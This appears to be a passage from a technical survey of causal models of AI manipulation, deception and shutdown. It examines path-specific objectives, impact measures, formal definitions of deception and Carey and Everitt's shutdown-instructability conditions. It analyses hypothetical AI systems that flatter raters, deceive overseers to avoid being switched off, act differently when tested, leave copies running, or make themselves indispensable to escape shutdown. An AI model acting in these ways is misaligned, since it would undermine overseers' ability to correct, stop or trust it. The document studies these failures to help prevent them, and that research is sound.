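Farquhar and colleagues also test a version of the agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. When it next makes a decision, the person is already in the river, so the agent treats the river as the person's fixed position and takes the short path for 10. On average it earns a reward of 1.43 and a corrected score of 0.9. An agent that took the long path after an accident would have a lower corrected score, because the detour doesn't undo the harm.

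Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. But an agent with no motive to push the person into the water also has no motive to keep them out of it. With the payoffs above, barging and then taking the long path would score 1 in the imagined world, the same as taking the long path at once. Only a penalty for delay, or a tie-breaking rule that happened to favour the second option, would stop the agent from barging. If the agent could also pull the person out, the objective would give it no reason to do so.

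### Estimating the natural distribution

To train an agent in this way, designers need values for a delicate state in a world that never happens. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get them:

- **Policy baseline.** The designers choose a trustworthy default policy and simulate how the delicate state would evolve under it. This is the most principled option, but it requires a simulation of the whole system that is good enough to answer counterfactual questions.
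- **State baseline.** The designers write down a rule for how the delicate state changes from one step to the next. They don't need a default policy or a full simulation, but they do need to know how the state tends to change by itself.
- **Fixed state.** The designers record the delicate state and hold it constant, as in the barging example. This works if they can measure the state and expect it to change little.

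Whichever option they choose, the value they fill in must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation. Otherwise the action would affect Z again and the control incentive would return. The value also shouldn't depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply. Ordinary training corresponds to filling in the delicate state that the agent's own behaviour produces.

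Even an inaccurate estimate of the delicate state removes the incentive to manipulate it. If the designers wrongly assume that a plain report creates goodwill of 0.3, the assistant still can't raise its score by changing the rater's mood. But it chooses its actions less well, because it tailors them to a level of goodwill that the rater neither has nor would have had after a plain report.

All three options also require the designers to measure at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when it consists of somebody's beliefs. The designers must then decide where the delicate state ends and the robust state begins. Farquhar and colleagues list this decision among their method's unsolved problems, because real situations are rarely already divided into variables.

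### What experiments cannot reveal

For a single step, designers can avoid simulation by running experiments on real users. In the report example, they could measure how accurate flattering reports are, how much goodwill plain reports create, and how raters score each combination of accuracy and goodwill. Combining these averages gives the expected rating of a flattering report with a plain report's goodwill, provided no hidden cause links the variables.

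Over several steps, experiments are generally not enough to identify path-specific effects, because of a theorem in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005). The paper's example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. It must take the value it has with AZT on the direct path and the value it would have had without AZT on the path through antibiotics, but no patient can be observed in both conditions.

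Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a "recanting witness", because it must carry one value along one path and a different value along another. A kept path runs from the action to the witness, and both a kept path and a cut path run from the witness to the outcome. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if the graph contains such a witness. If it contains none, and no hidden causes link the variables, experiments can identify the effect. Experiments can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so are not a recanting witness.

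Farquhar and colleagues reverse this condition, stating that experiments cannot identify the effect if and only if there is no such variable. This appears to be a slip, because they then attribute the problem to a recanting witness, in line with the original theorem. Their witness is the robust state after the first action. It affects the reward directly, along a path that the objective keeps, and later delicate states, along arrows that the objective cuts.

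The proof by Avin and colleagues uses two models that make the same predictions for every possible experiment but different predictions about individuals. The proof's numbers can be adapted to an example about a recommender. Suppose two-thirds of users stay on a site after seeing its usual post, and one-third stay after seeing a new one. Staying makes a user trust the site, and trust is the delicate state. The site earns 1 from each user who both stays and trusts it, and an advertiser pays it an extra 0.5 for showing the new post.

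In one population, two-thirds of users would stay only after the usual post, and the other third only after the new one. In another population, a third would stay after either post, a third only after the usual one, and a third after neither. In both populations, an experiment would show that two-thirds of users stay after the usual post and one-third after the new one.

When the usual post is the default, the path-specific objective counts users who would stay after the new post and whose trust comes from having stayed after the usual one. The first population has no such users, so the new post scores 0.5. They make up a third of the second population, so the new post scores 0.83 there. The usual post scores 0.67 in both. The agent should therefore show the usual post to the first population and the new post to the second, but the designers cannot find out by experiment which population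 they have.

Stronger assumptions can resolve this problem. Avin and colleagues note that it doesn't arise in linear models, where every effect is a fixed multiple of its cause. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in a simulator, designers can assume the kind of independence between counterfactual outcomes that experiments can't establish. They add that milder assumptions sometimes give upper and lower bounds. For real users, a multi-step path-specific objective depends on a model of the users that designers can only partly check against data.

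### Trying to avoid influence and not trying to influence

An impact measure is another way to protect a delicate state. It penalises the agent for the difference between the actual state and the state that a safe default would have produced. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies this to user preferences. Its default is a recommender that picks content at random, to approximate having no recommender.

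Impact measures and path-specific objectives need the same counterfactual estimate but use it differently. The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) summarizes impact measures as "(Try to) avoid change" and path-specific objectives as "Don't try to change".

The difference shows up if the assistant can also add to its vivid report an insult that exactly cancels the goodwill. Let the impact penalty be 3 for each unit of goodwill above or below what a plain report would create.

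| Report | S | Z | Actual rating | Path-specific score | Rating minus impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Flattering** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Vivid** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Vivid with insult** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both methods rule out flattery, but the impact penalty gives the assistant a reason to add the insult. The assistant still has a control incentive on goodwill, and now acts on it by holding goodwill at the default level. Similarly, a recommender with such a penalty could gain by steering users away from new interests that its useful recommendations would otherwise have prompted. The path-specific assistant has no reason either to add the insult or to leave it out.

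The result also depends on the size of the penalty. Below 2, the vivid report beats the insulting one, and below 1, flattery beats a plain report again. A path-specific objective has no penalty size to set. But a large enough penalty limits the actual change in the delicate state, whatever the agent's reasons, so it offers some protection when the state is unstable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* acknowledges that the penalty will also fall on some harmless policies, because no list of safe changes is likely to be complete.

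Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an even stricter rule, which allows only policies under which people's preferences evolve exactly as they would without the AI system. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing.

They also define an incentive for influence more broadly than Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive. For them, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes preferences evolve differently than they would have without the system. If we treat goodwill as a preference and the plain report as inaction, even the path-specific objective creates this incentive in the choice between plain, flattering and vivid reports, because the best choice is the vivid report, which changes goodwill. The two definitions classify the same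 behaviour differently because a control incentive depends on what the agent uses to achieve its objective, while an incentive for influence depends on how the person's preferences change.

### Defaults, feedback loops and the choice of what is delicate

Carroll and colleagues group the path-specific objective with others that judge each action by the preferences a person would have had without the AI system. They raise two objections to this group.

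First, path-specific objectives can still lead to harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. If his AI assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and discovers that he hates it. The assistant judges its actions by the preferences Derek would have had if he had never tried, so it keeps encouraging him even though the actual Derek rates every step at −10. The assistant isn't trying to change his preferences. They change because his life does, and his life belongs to the robust state. Farquhar and colleagues can correctly reply that their proof doesn't guarantee safety for unstable states. But Derek's career decision is an ordinary one, and preferences often change with experience, so the stability condition may exclude many of the long-term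 relationships in which manipulation is most worrying.

Second, the objective gives the agent no incentive to improve people's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman, Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise. Once she is energetic, she is glad it did. They also describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The two cases have the same mathematical structure. With inaction as the default and the person's attitude as the delicate state, a path-specific agent doesn't try to change either person's attitude. That seems right for Bob, but it defeats the purpose of a personal trainer.

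A designer could avoid this result by treating Diana's motivation as robust and rewarding the trainer for raising it, but nothing in the model justifies treating Bob's beliefs differently. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". The method makes this choice easier in one respect, because people can often agree that political views are off limits more easily than they can agree on which views a system should promote, but the designer must still decide what is off limits.

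The choice of default can matter just as much, though it doesn't in the report example. With flattery as the default, goodwill is fixed at 1, so the plain report scores 3 and the flattering one scores 2. The ranking stays the same because goodwill adds the same amount to every report's score. But in a recommender system, the delicate state usually determines which action is better. If the default policy shows gossip all day and would turn users into gossip lovers, a path-specific agent will serve the gossip that those hypothetical users would click on.

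Inaction isn't always available as a neutral default. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show only news or clickbait. To define the natural course of events, they used what a recommender based on upvotes would show, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". They still defend such baselines as useful for analysis, and argue that designers who can't say what inaction would mean should be especially careful about influence.

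Feedback loops cause a further problem, because the natural distribution normally starts afresh from the current state at every decision. This lets the agent in the barging example adapt to accidents, but it also makes the agent accept all past influence as natural. Suppose a user slightly prefers sport, the recommender shows more sport because the user likes it, and the preference grows. At the next decision, the stronger preference is the starting point. The system can create a filter bubble without a motive to do so at any step. In the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it.

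Designers could instead fix the delicate state at its first-day value. Past drift would no longer affect the objective, but the system would keep serving preferences that the user may have had good reasons to abandon. Adding an impact penalty would counter the drift more directly, but it would also bring back the incentive to hold people to a baseline.

No direct extension of path-specific objectives that solves these problems seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest later method is *MONA*, which removes control incentives based on when a state occurs rather than which part of the world it concerns. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have a control incentive on the next state and every later one. A MONA agent can have one only on the next state and on the reward and approval it receives for the current step. Its designers don't need to decide which parts of the world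 are delicate or estimate how those parts would have evolved. But the path from the agent's action to the overseer's immediate approval remains, so an agent that can flatter its overseer within a single step still has an incentive to do so.

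## Games in which the AI system can deceive its overseer

Path-specific objectives take the overseer's reactions as given. For example, a flattering report produces goodwill whatever the rater thinks of the assistant's motives. Real overseers also interpret what an AI system does. If they treat good behaviour as a sign of safety, a system whose objective is better served if it keeps running can gain by behaving well, whether or not it is safe. To represent this, the modeller again treats the overseer as a player, but now one who draws conclusions from the system's behaviour.

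### A shared utility that only the human knows

The AI system has the least reason to deceive when both players want the same thing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive identical rewards, but only the human knows the reward function. Communication needs no separate reward, because both players receive more reward when the human acts in ways that teach the robot and the robot learns from them.

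Hammond and colleagues draw a short version of this as a causal game. At each step both players see the current state and act, the state changes, and a reward follows that only the human observes. To find the robot's incentives at its second decision, they treat all earlier actions as fixed, which leaves a diagram with a single decision. A path runs from the human's preferences through the human's latest action to the robot's decision, so the graph admits a response incentive, meaning that the robot's best choice can depend on those preferences, as a designer would hope. Another path runs from the robot's decision through the next state to the reward, so the graph also admits a control incentive on the next state, and the robot needs some incentive of this kind to do anything useful.

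Hammond and colleagues don't discuss deception here, but the payoffs give the robot little motive for it. If the robot misleads the human into a worse choice, its own utility falls by as much as the human's. The robot also has little to lie about, because the human sees the state too.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the utility is shared, which fails if designers train the robot on the human's ratings instead.

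As with other methods that infer a person's goals, a mistaken model of the human also worsens the results. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares "literal" humans, who simply pursue their goals, with "pedagogic" humans, who choose actions that teach the robot. In any game with a common payoff, a robot that expects a literal human but meets a pedagogic one does better than a robot that expects a pedagogic human but meets a literal one.

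A robot can sometimes gain by deceiving a human even when they share a utility function. Suppose the robot knows that a medicine works, and that the human will refuse it after reading a list of its harmless side effects. If both players receive a utility of 1 if the human takes the medicine and 0 otherwise, hiding the list raises the shared utility from 0 to 1. A human who reasoned well would take the medicine anyway, so the robot would gain nothing by hiding the list. The argument that a shared utility removes the incentive to deceive therefore also depends on the human making good use of accurate information.

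In some ways this game is closer to a single-agent problem, with the agent's knowledge split between two bodies. The 2016 paper reduces the search for the best pair of policies to a decision problem for a single agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) presents an algorithm that identifies which decisions in a causal model belong to which agent. In this game, the algorithm wrongly assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to the same agent, and the paper leaves fixing this error to future work.

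### Defining deception by behaviour

An AI system has more reason to deceive its overseer when it knows something the overseer doesn't and the two want different things. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) builds on the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by what agents do and would do in other situations, which avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds.

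Their main example adapts a standard signalling game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its type, but the other player, the target, does not. The target sees whether the signaller defends or retreats, then decides whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. Each cell below gives the signaller's payoff, then the target's.

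| Signaller | Target attacks | Target does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong, defends** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Strong, retreats** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Weak, defends** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Weak, retreats** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but retreating would provoke an attack and leave it with 1. The target learns nothing from seeing the signaller defend, so it relies on the 0.9 probability of strength and doesn't attack. (In another equilibrium both types retreat and the target attacks anyone who defends. Game theorists usually reject equilibria of this kind, because only a strong signaller could hope to gain by defending.)

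Ward and colleagues say that an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false. To apply this definition to the target, we add an information link that shows it the signaller's type. With this link, the target attacks weak signallers and spares strong ones. In the original game, it spares everyone who defends, just as it would if it knew they were strong. So when a signaller defends, the target believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false if the signaller is weak.

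An agent intends to influence a variable if that influence was its reason for deciding as it did, so that it would have decided differently had the effect already been in place. We can test the signaller's intention by comparing its policy of always defending with an honest policy, under which strong signallers defend and weak ones retreat. Always defending earns 2.9 on average against the target's equilibrium policy, while the honest policy earns 2.8. If the target were certain not to attack, always defending would still earn 2.9, but the honest policy would earn 3. The signaller would then switch to the honest policy, so it always defends in order to prevent an attack.

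A signaller deceives a target about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the statement, and the statement is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the statement.

The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. Because its behaviour doesn't depend on its type, on this definition it doesn't believe that it is strong, so the third condition holds. The signaller therefore deceives the target whenever it is weak.

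The conditions for deception exclude accidents and honest mistakes. In one case, a submarine truthfully reports the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and another submarine draws the wrong conclusion. The sender meant to influence the other submarine's course but not to mislead it. In another case, a tennis umpire with a 99% accurate view wrongly calls a ball in. The player comes to believe the false call, but the umpire believes it too.

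### Acceptance and degrees of belief

In equilibrium, the target in the signalling game correctly estimates that 90% of signallers are strong, and it acts as though it knew that every signaller defends. Ward and colleagues' notion of belief is closer to what philosophers call acceptance, which means acting as though something were certain. They argue that acceptance is the relevant notion when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour.

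This means the definition doesn't distinguish between degrees of belief. If the probability of a strong signaller were 0.51 instead of 0.9, the target would still spare everyone who defends, and the definition would still classify the target as believing that they are strong. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a regret-based measure of how deceptive an agent is in terms of beliefs, actions and utility. It also examines how well the resulting behaviour matches people's judgements about deception.

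The condition on the signaller's own belief has a similar weakness. Suppose a weak signaller receives a faulty report that it is strong. It defends, as it would have done without the report, so its behaviour still doesn't respond to its type and the definition still classifies it as a deceiver, though by Carson's standard it made an honest mistake. An AI system that always claims to have finished its task would raise the same difficulty, because its claims alone would not show what it believed.

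### Three examples from the first version

The original definition, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), did not refer to belief or intention. It defined an incentive to deceive in three steps. At a Nash equilibrium, a signaller has an incentive to influence the target's decision if some inferior policy would have led to a different decision, whichever best response the target chose. The signaller has an incentive to signal a variable if its incentive to influence the decision would disappear once the target could observe that variable. This is an incentive to deceive if the target also acts differently than it would after observing the variable.

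In the main example, a human can switch off an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences. The system gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human switches it off. An aligned system also gains 1 for helping and loses 1 for not helping, and these two payoffs are reversed for an unaligned system. The human gains 1 for keeping an aligned system on or switching an unaligned one off, and otherwise loses 1.

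In equilibrium, the system always helps, and the human switches it off only if it doesn't. An unaligned system earns 10 − 1 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing. It has an incentive to deceive the human, who would switch it off if they knew its type. The human's average payoff is 0, no better than guessing.

The other two examples test how broadly the definition applies. One adapts AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's thought experiment about a vault that may or may not contain a diamond. The AI system knows whether the diamond is there and can report this plainly or as coordinates too precise for any human to interpret. It gains 1 for the coordinates and nothing for a plain answer, so it always gives the coordinates and the human has to guess. Ward and colleagues count this as an incentive to deceive, though the system gains nothing from the human's ignorance.

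In the remaining example, an AI system can reveal or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The report predicts a nuclear attack with probability p. The human wants to launch missiles only if an attack is coming, and the system wants to prevent any launch. If p is below 0.5, a human without the report won't launch, so the system withholds it and has an incentive to deceive. If p is above 0.5, a human without the report will launch, so the system does better to reveal it, since it might predict no attack. The system then has no incentive to deceive.

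In the same paper, Ward and colleagues suggested separating intentional deception from deception as a side effect. By the end of 2022, *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, 2022) had moved to a definition based on the philosophical literature, and the 2023 paper keeps this approach. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use the same three conditions, taken from a longer paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. They test intention explicitly against an alternative policy and train agents on the signalling game.

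The change matters most for the vault. The system's utility doesn't depend on what the human decides, so it would have no reason to act differently if that decision were guaranteed. Under the later definition, it doesn't intend to influence the human and therefore doesn't deceive. But the human knows no more than before, so a designer who tested only for intentional deception would miss the problem.

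The later definition still seems to cover the withheld report. When p is below 0.5 and an attack is coming, the human wrongly acts as though none is. The system withholds the report to prevent a launch and would do so even if it knew of the attack, so its behaviour doesn't show that it believes the human is safe. Carson's definition requires only that deceivers lack the false belief, so they don't need to know the truth.

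### When honest signals help the overseer

Ward and colleagues proved two main properties of the 2022 definition. One is that nobody has an incentive to deceive a target about a variable that the target observes at every decision. The signalling condition requires an incentive to influence the target that disappears when an information link from the variable to the target's decisions is added. If the target already observes the variable, adding the link leaves the game unchanged, so the incentive can't disappear and the condition fails.

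The guarantee covers only the variable that the overseer observes. An overseer who watches the diamond through a camera observes only the image, and an AI system may benefit from falsifying that image, as in the grid with rocks and diamonds.

The other property concerns truthful policies. A policy truthfully signals a variable if the target acts as though it had observed the variable, whatever best responses the other players choose. In a two-player game, a signaller with an incentive to signal a variable has an incentive to deceive the target about it exactly when its policy isn't truthful. If the signaller also affects the target's utility only through the target's decisions, a truthful policy gives the target at least as much utility as any other. In the shutdown example, a system that helped only when aligned would raise the human's average utility from 0 to 1.

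The condition about utility is restrictive, because people use AI systems to get work done as well as to get information. Suppose the human in the shutdown example also gains 3 whenever the system helps. A truthful system would help half the time, giving the human 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on average. A deceptive system always helps, giving 0 + 3 = 3, so the human is better off being deceived, at least within this single round.

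With more than two players, deception is no longer equivalent to a lack of truthfulness. A policy may convey the truth in the actual equilibrium but fail to do so if a third player chooses a different best response. Such a policy isn't truthful, but the signaller may have no incentive to deceive.

Ward and colleagues also distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system accurately conveys the facts, while an honest one accurately conveys what it has observed or believes. Honesty is easier to demand of a system with limited knowledge, but it gives weaker protection. A system could satisfy some definitions of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs and then reporting them accurately.

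### Intended effects and side effects

The later definition of deception needs an account of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) developed one for settings with a single decision. As a first approximation, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

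In the report example, Carey's version of intent removes the goodwill from the flattering report, whereas this one adds it to the plain report. Under both versions, the assistant intends the goodwill.

An agent may act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose a donation costs someone 1.5 and brings three benefits worth 1 each: helping people, impressing friends and reducing a tax bill. Donating is worth 1.5 overall. Keeping the money would be worth only 1 if the person got one of the benefits anyway, but 2 if they got two. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good. Every pair of benefits is such a set, so the donor intends all three. An unwanted newsletter that comes with the donation belongs to no such set, so the donor doesn't intend it. They apply the same test to circumstances, so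 that an agent doesn't count as intending outcomes that chance would have brought about anyway.

This definition corrects an earlier one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which Hammond and colleagues had adapted to causal games. Under the earlier definition, an agent can intend outcomes that it doesn't think it can influence. The new definition has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive.

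Cutting the path through the overseer's decision to the AI system's utility would remove the intention that deception requires. But Sahbane and colleagues note that an AI system trained this way would also not try to persuade, teach or coordinate with a human.

### Manipulation and covert influence

Manipulation, unlike deception, may not require a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It represents incentives using the control incentive, and argues that a system that can easily change people will often have one, since its reward usually depends on what they do.

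*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) says a system has intent in this sense if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This need not resemble human deliberation. The criterion separates systematic influence from chance effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user.

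The report game from the start shows that an assistant can manipulate a rater without deceiving them. In one of its equilibria, the assistant flatters the rater, which works through goodwill, and the rater skims the report. A rater who could see a report's accuracy would check only accurate reports, so on the behavioural definition of belief, a rater who skims believes, correctly, that the report is inaccurate.

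It is also hard to call this flattery covert, because each player in a Nash equilibrium responds as though it knew the others' policies. The rater expects flattery, and the target in the signalling game expects every signaller to defend. If covert influence means influence that its target doesn't expect, it can't occur in an equilibrium between fully informed players.

A modeller can still represent a hidden objective as a variable that the overseer doesn't observe. In the shutdown example, this variable is the system's type, which determines whether it wants to help. The human would act differently after seeing the type, so concealing the objective makes a difference. Checking whether the human would act differently resembles the last step of the 2022 definition of deception, and it fits the part of the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that concerns hidden objectives.

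Hidden methods are harder to handle. People may know that an app profits from their attention and still not notice which features keep them scrolling. Telling them the objective might not change their behaviour, in which case the test would find no covert influence. The modeller could instead represent them as having a mistaken picture of the game, as hypergame theory does. This is a branch of game theory for players who are unsure which game they are in. But the results would then depend on what the modeller assumes people fail to notice.

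A more basic objection is that covertness may be the wrong thing to measure. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts that more covert influence tends to be more manipulative, but warns that covertness is only a proxy and that relying on it can backfire. A rule that banned only covert influence would permit the open flattery in the report game. Treating covertness as one dimension among several avoids this problem, but the designer must then decide how to weight them.

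### Whether behaviour reveals intention

An agent's intentions normally depend on its beliefs about the world. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. An observer who had the correct causal model but didn't know Louis's beliefs could easily conclude that he did intend it.

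Ward and colleagues therefore give two versions of their definition of intention, one based on the agent's own causal model and the other on its behaviour in the actual world. They prove that the two agree if the agent is robustly optimal (it continues to choose well when its environment changes) and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. They use the behavioural version to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models.

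Trained systems may not meet these conditions. Suppose training has taught a signaller to defend, and we then guarantee that the target won't attack. If the signaller still defends, it doesn't count as intending to prevent an attack under the behavioural test. It may be defending out of fixed habit, or it may not understand the guarantee or not believe it, but the target is equally misled in each case.

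A different test would be to retrain the signaller under the guarantee. If it then learned to retreat when weak, we could conclude that the risk of attack had shaped the original policy. This fits the view, which Sahbane and colleagues adopt from *Discovering Agents*, that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. But the result would apply to the signaller together with its training process, and we might learn little from it about what the trained network computes when it defends.

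Internal reasoning arguably matters to an overseer only insofar as it affects behaviour. If two systems would act identically in every situation, they pose the same danger, even if only one of them represents the overseer's beliefs internally. This is a good reason to define deception by behaviour, but it assumes that we know how a system would act in situations nobody has tried. This is hardest to know for a system that can recognise a test, since it could retreat when weak during the test and defend afterwards, or do the reverse to hide its intention. Ward and colleagues (2023) concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. Evidence about a system's internal computations could help the overseer predict behaviour that the test did not elicit.

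## Shutdown commands and questions about what the AI system knows

People often have to oversee an AI system without knowing what it believes or intends. It would help if they could stop the system at any time and get honest answers about what it knows. Researchers have used causal influence diagrams to work out what would guarantee each of these.

### The shutdown game

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reduce the problem of stopping an AI system to one request and two decisions. Carey calls this model a shutdown game. Events happen in the following order:

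1. The system makes a decision D1, which stands for everything it does before the overseer considers stopping it.
2. The overseer makes a request H, where 0 means "shut down" and 1 means "carry on".
3. The system makes a decision D2 about whether to comply.
4. The variable S becomes 0 if the system has shut down, along with any other systems it has created.
5. The overseer receives a utility U, where 0 is a neutral level.

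The diagram must contain a path from D1 through H, D2 and S to U, and may contain other variables and arrows. A system that runs for a long time faces a new shutdown game at every moment it could be stopped, and D1 includes all its earlier behaviour.

The AI system is the only player, despite the name. The overseer's request is an ordinary variable, so the function that determines it can represent a careless or irrational person as easily as a sensible one. U is the overseer's utility, and the system may be pursuing something else.

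Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. A "stop" button for this chatbot can fail in several ways. The chatbot may ignore a request to stop and open a new window. It may steer the conversation so that the user never makes the request. It may also have launched a copy of itself that keeps running after the original stops. D2 and S are separate variables in the model to allow for this last case, in which a system tries to comply but its earlier actions have made a full shutdown impossible.

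### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Write U₀ for the utility the overseer would get if the system shut down, whatever the request. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The system would certainly shut down if the overseer asked it to, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Because of the do-operation, this covers requests that the overseer would never actually make.
- **Vigilance.** The overseer requests shutdown whenever E[U | observations] < E[U₀ | observations]. The observations are the overseer's, and the left side assumes the policy that the system really has. A vigilant overseer may also request shutdown when there is no need.
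- **Caution.** Shutting the system down does no harm on average, so E[U₀] ≥ 0.

They call a policy shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the overseer is vigilant. They prove that the overseer's expected utility under such a policy is at least 0.

The proof divides the overseer's possible observations into two groups. The first, A, contains those after which shutting down is better on average than leaving the system to its policy. After any observation in A, a vigilant overseer requests shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the overseer gets U₀. After any other observation, the overseer gets at least as much as U₀ on average, by the definition of A. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], and caution makes E[U₀] at least 0.

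A variation on the chatbot example shows why the proof needs all three conditions. Suppose a conversation is worth 1 to half of users and −2 to the other half, and each user knows which half they are in. Stopping is worth 0 unless the chatbot has lowered that value.

| What the chatbot does | Failed condition | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops when asked, without pressure or penalty** | none | 0.5 |
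| **Opens a new window when asked to stop** | obedience | −0.5 |
| **Leaves a copy of itself running** | obedience | −0.5 |
| **Persuades every user to stay** | vigilance | −0.5 |
| **Takes charge of users' files, so that stopping costs them 5** | caution | −0.5 |

In the last row, a user who dislikes the conversation is right not to end it, because continuing gives −2 and ending it gives −5. The chatbot would obey a request to shut down and hasn't distorted anyone's judgement, but it has avoided shutdown by making itself indispensable.

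The guarantee holds on average, not in every case. A vigilant overseer can let a system continue when the expected benefit is positive, given what the overseer can see, and still be harmed on a particular occasion.

### What the conditions leave out

Carey and Everitt meant shutdown instructability to be a precise version of corrigibility. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced that term in 2015 for systems that tolerate or assist correction, don't manipulate or deceive their programmers, repair broken safety measures, and keep any new systems they create under the programmers' control. Obedience covers most of this list, because S is 0 only when the request has taken effect and every subsidiary system has stopped.

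A cautious system that ensures vigilance can still manipulate its overseer in some ways. It cannot use threats or lies to escape a shutdown that the overseer needs, but it may influence the overseer's mood, preferences or other instructions if it does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A system could also manipulate its overseer into being vigilant.

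These gaps arise partly because the definition depends on what the system does, whereas Soares and colleagues also cared about what it tries to do. But this also means testers don't need access to the system's internals or an assumption that it maximises a utility function. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which counts a policy as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down, even if it delays or inappropriately influences the decision first. The paper describes shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced.

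A system might also shut down at the right times without needing instructions. Carey and Everitt call such a system shutdown aligned, and prove that it too benefits the overseer if it is cautious. However, it can leave the overseer with little control. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its users into requesting the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they request, so it stops exactly when it should. But if the users changed their minds and wanted it to obey them, it would still do the opposite of what they requested.

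A policy is non-obstructive for a given change in the overseer's values, and in the requests that follow from them, if it would still do at least as well as shutting down after that change. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, because an indispensable system can outperform shutdown by making shutdown terrible.

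This result explains why the conditions are so strict. If a system would disobey even one request that never comes up in practice, that disobedience would harm the overseer under some change of values.

### Indifference methods

A system trained to maximise long-term reward usually loses reward by shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown requests. Indifference methods are meant to remove this reason by changing the system's objective.

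*Utility indifference* gives the system extra utility as compensation when the overseer requests shutdown, so that the system expects the same total utility with or without the request. Before the request, the system therefore acts as though none will come. *Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead scores each policy in two imagined worlds, one where the overseer certainly requests shutdown and one where the overseer certainly doesn't. The system cannot affect how much each world counts toward the score. This is a path-specific objective that cuts the path from D1 to H.

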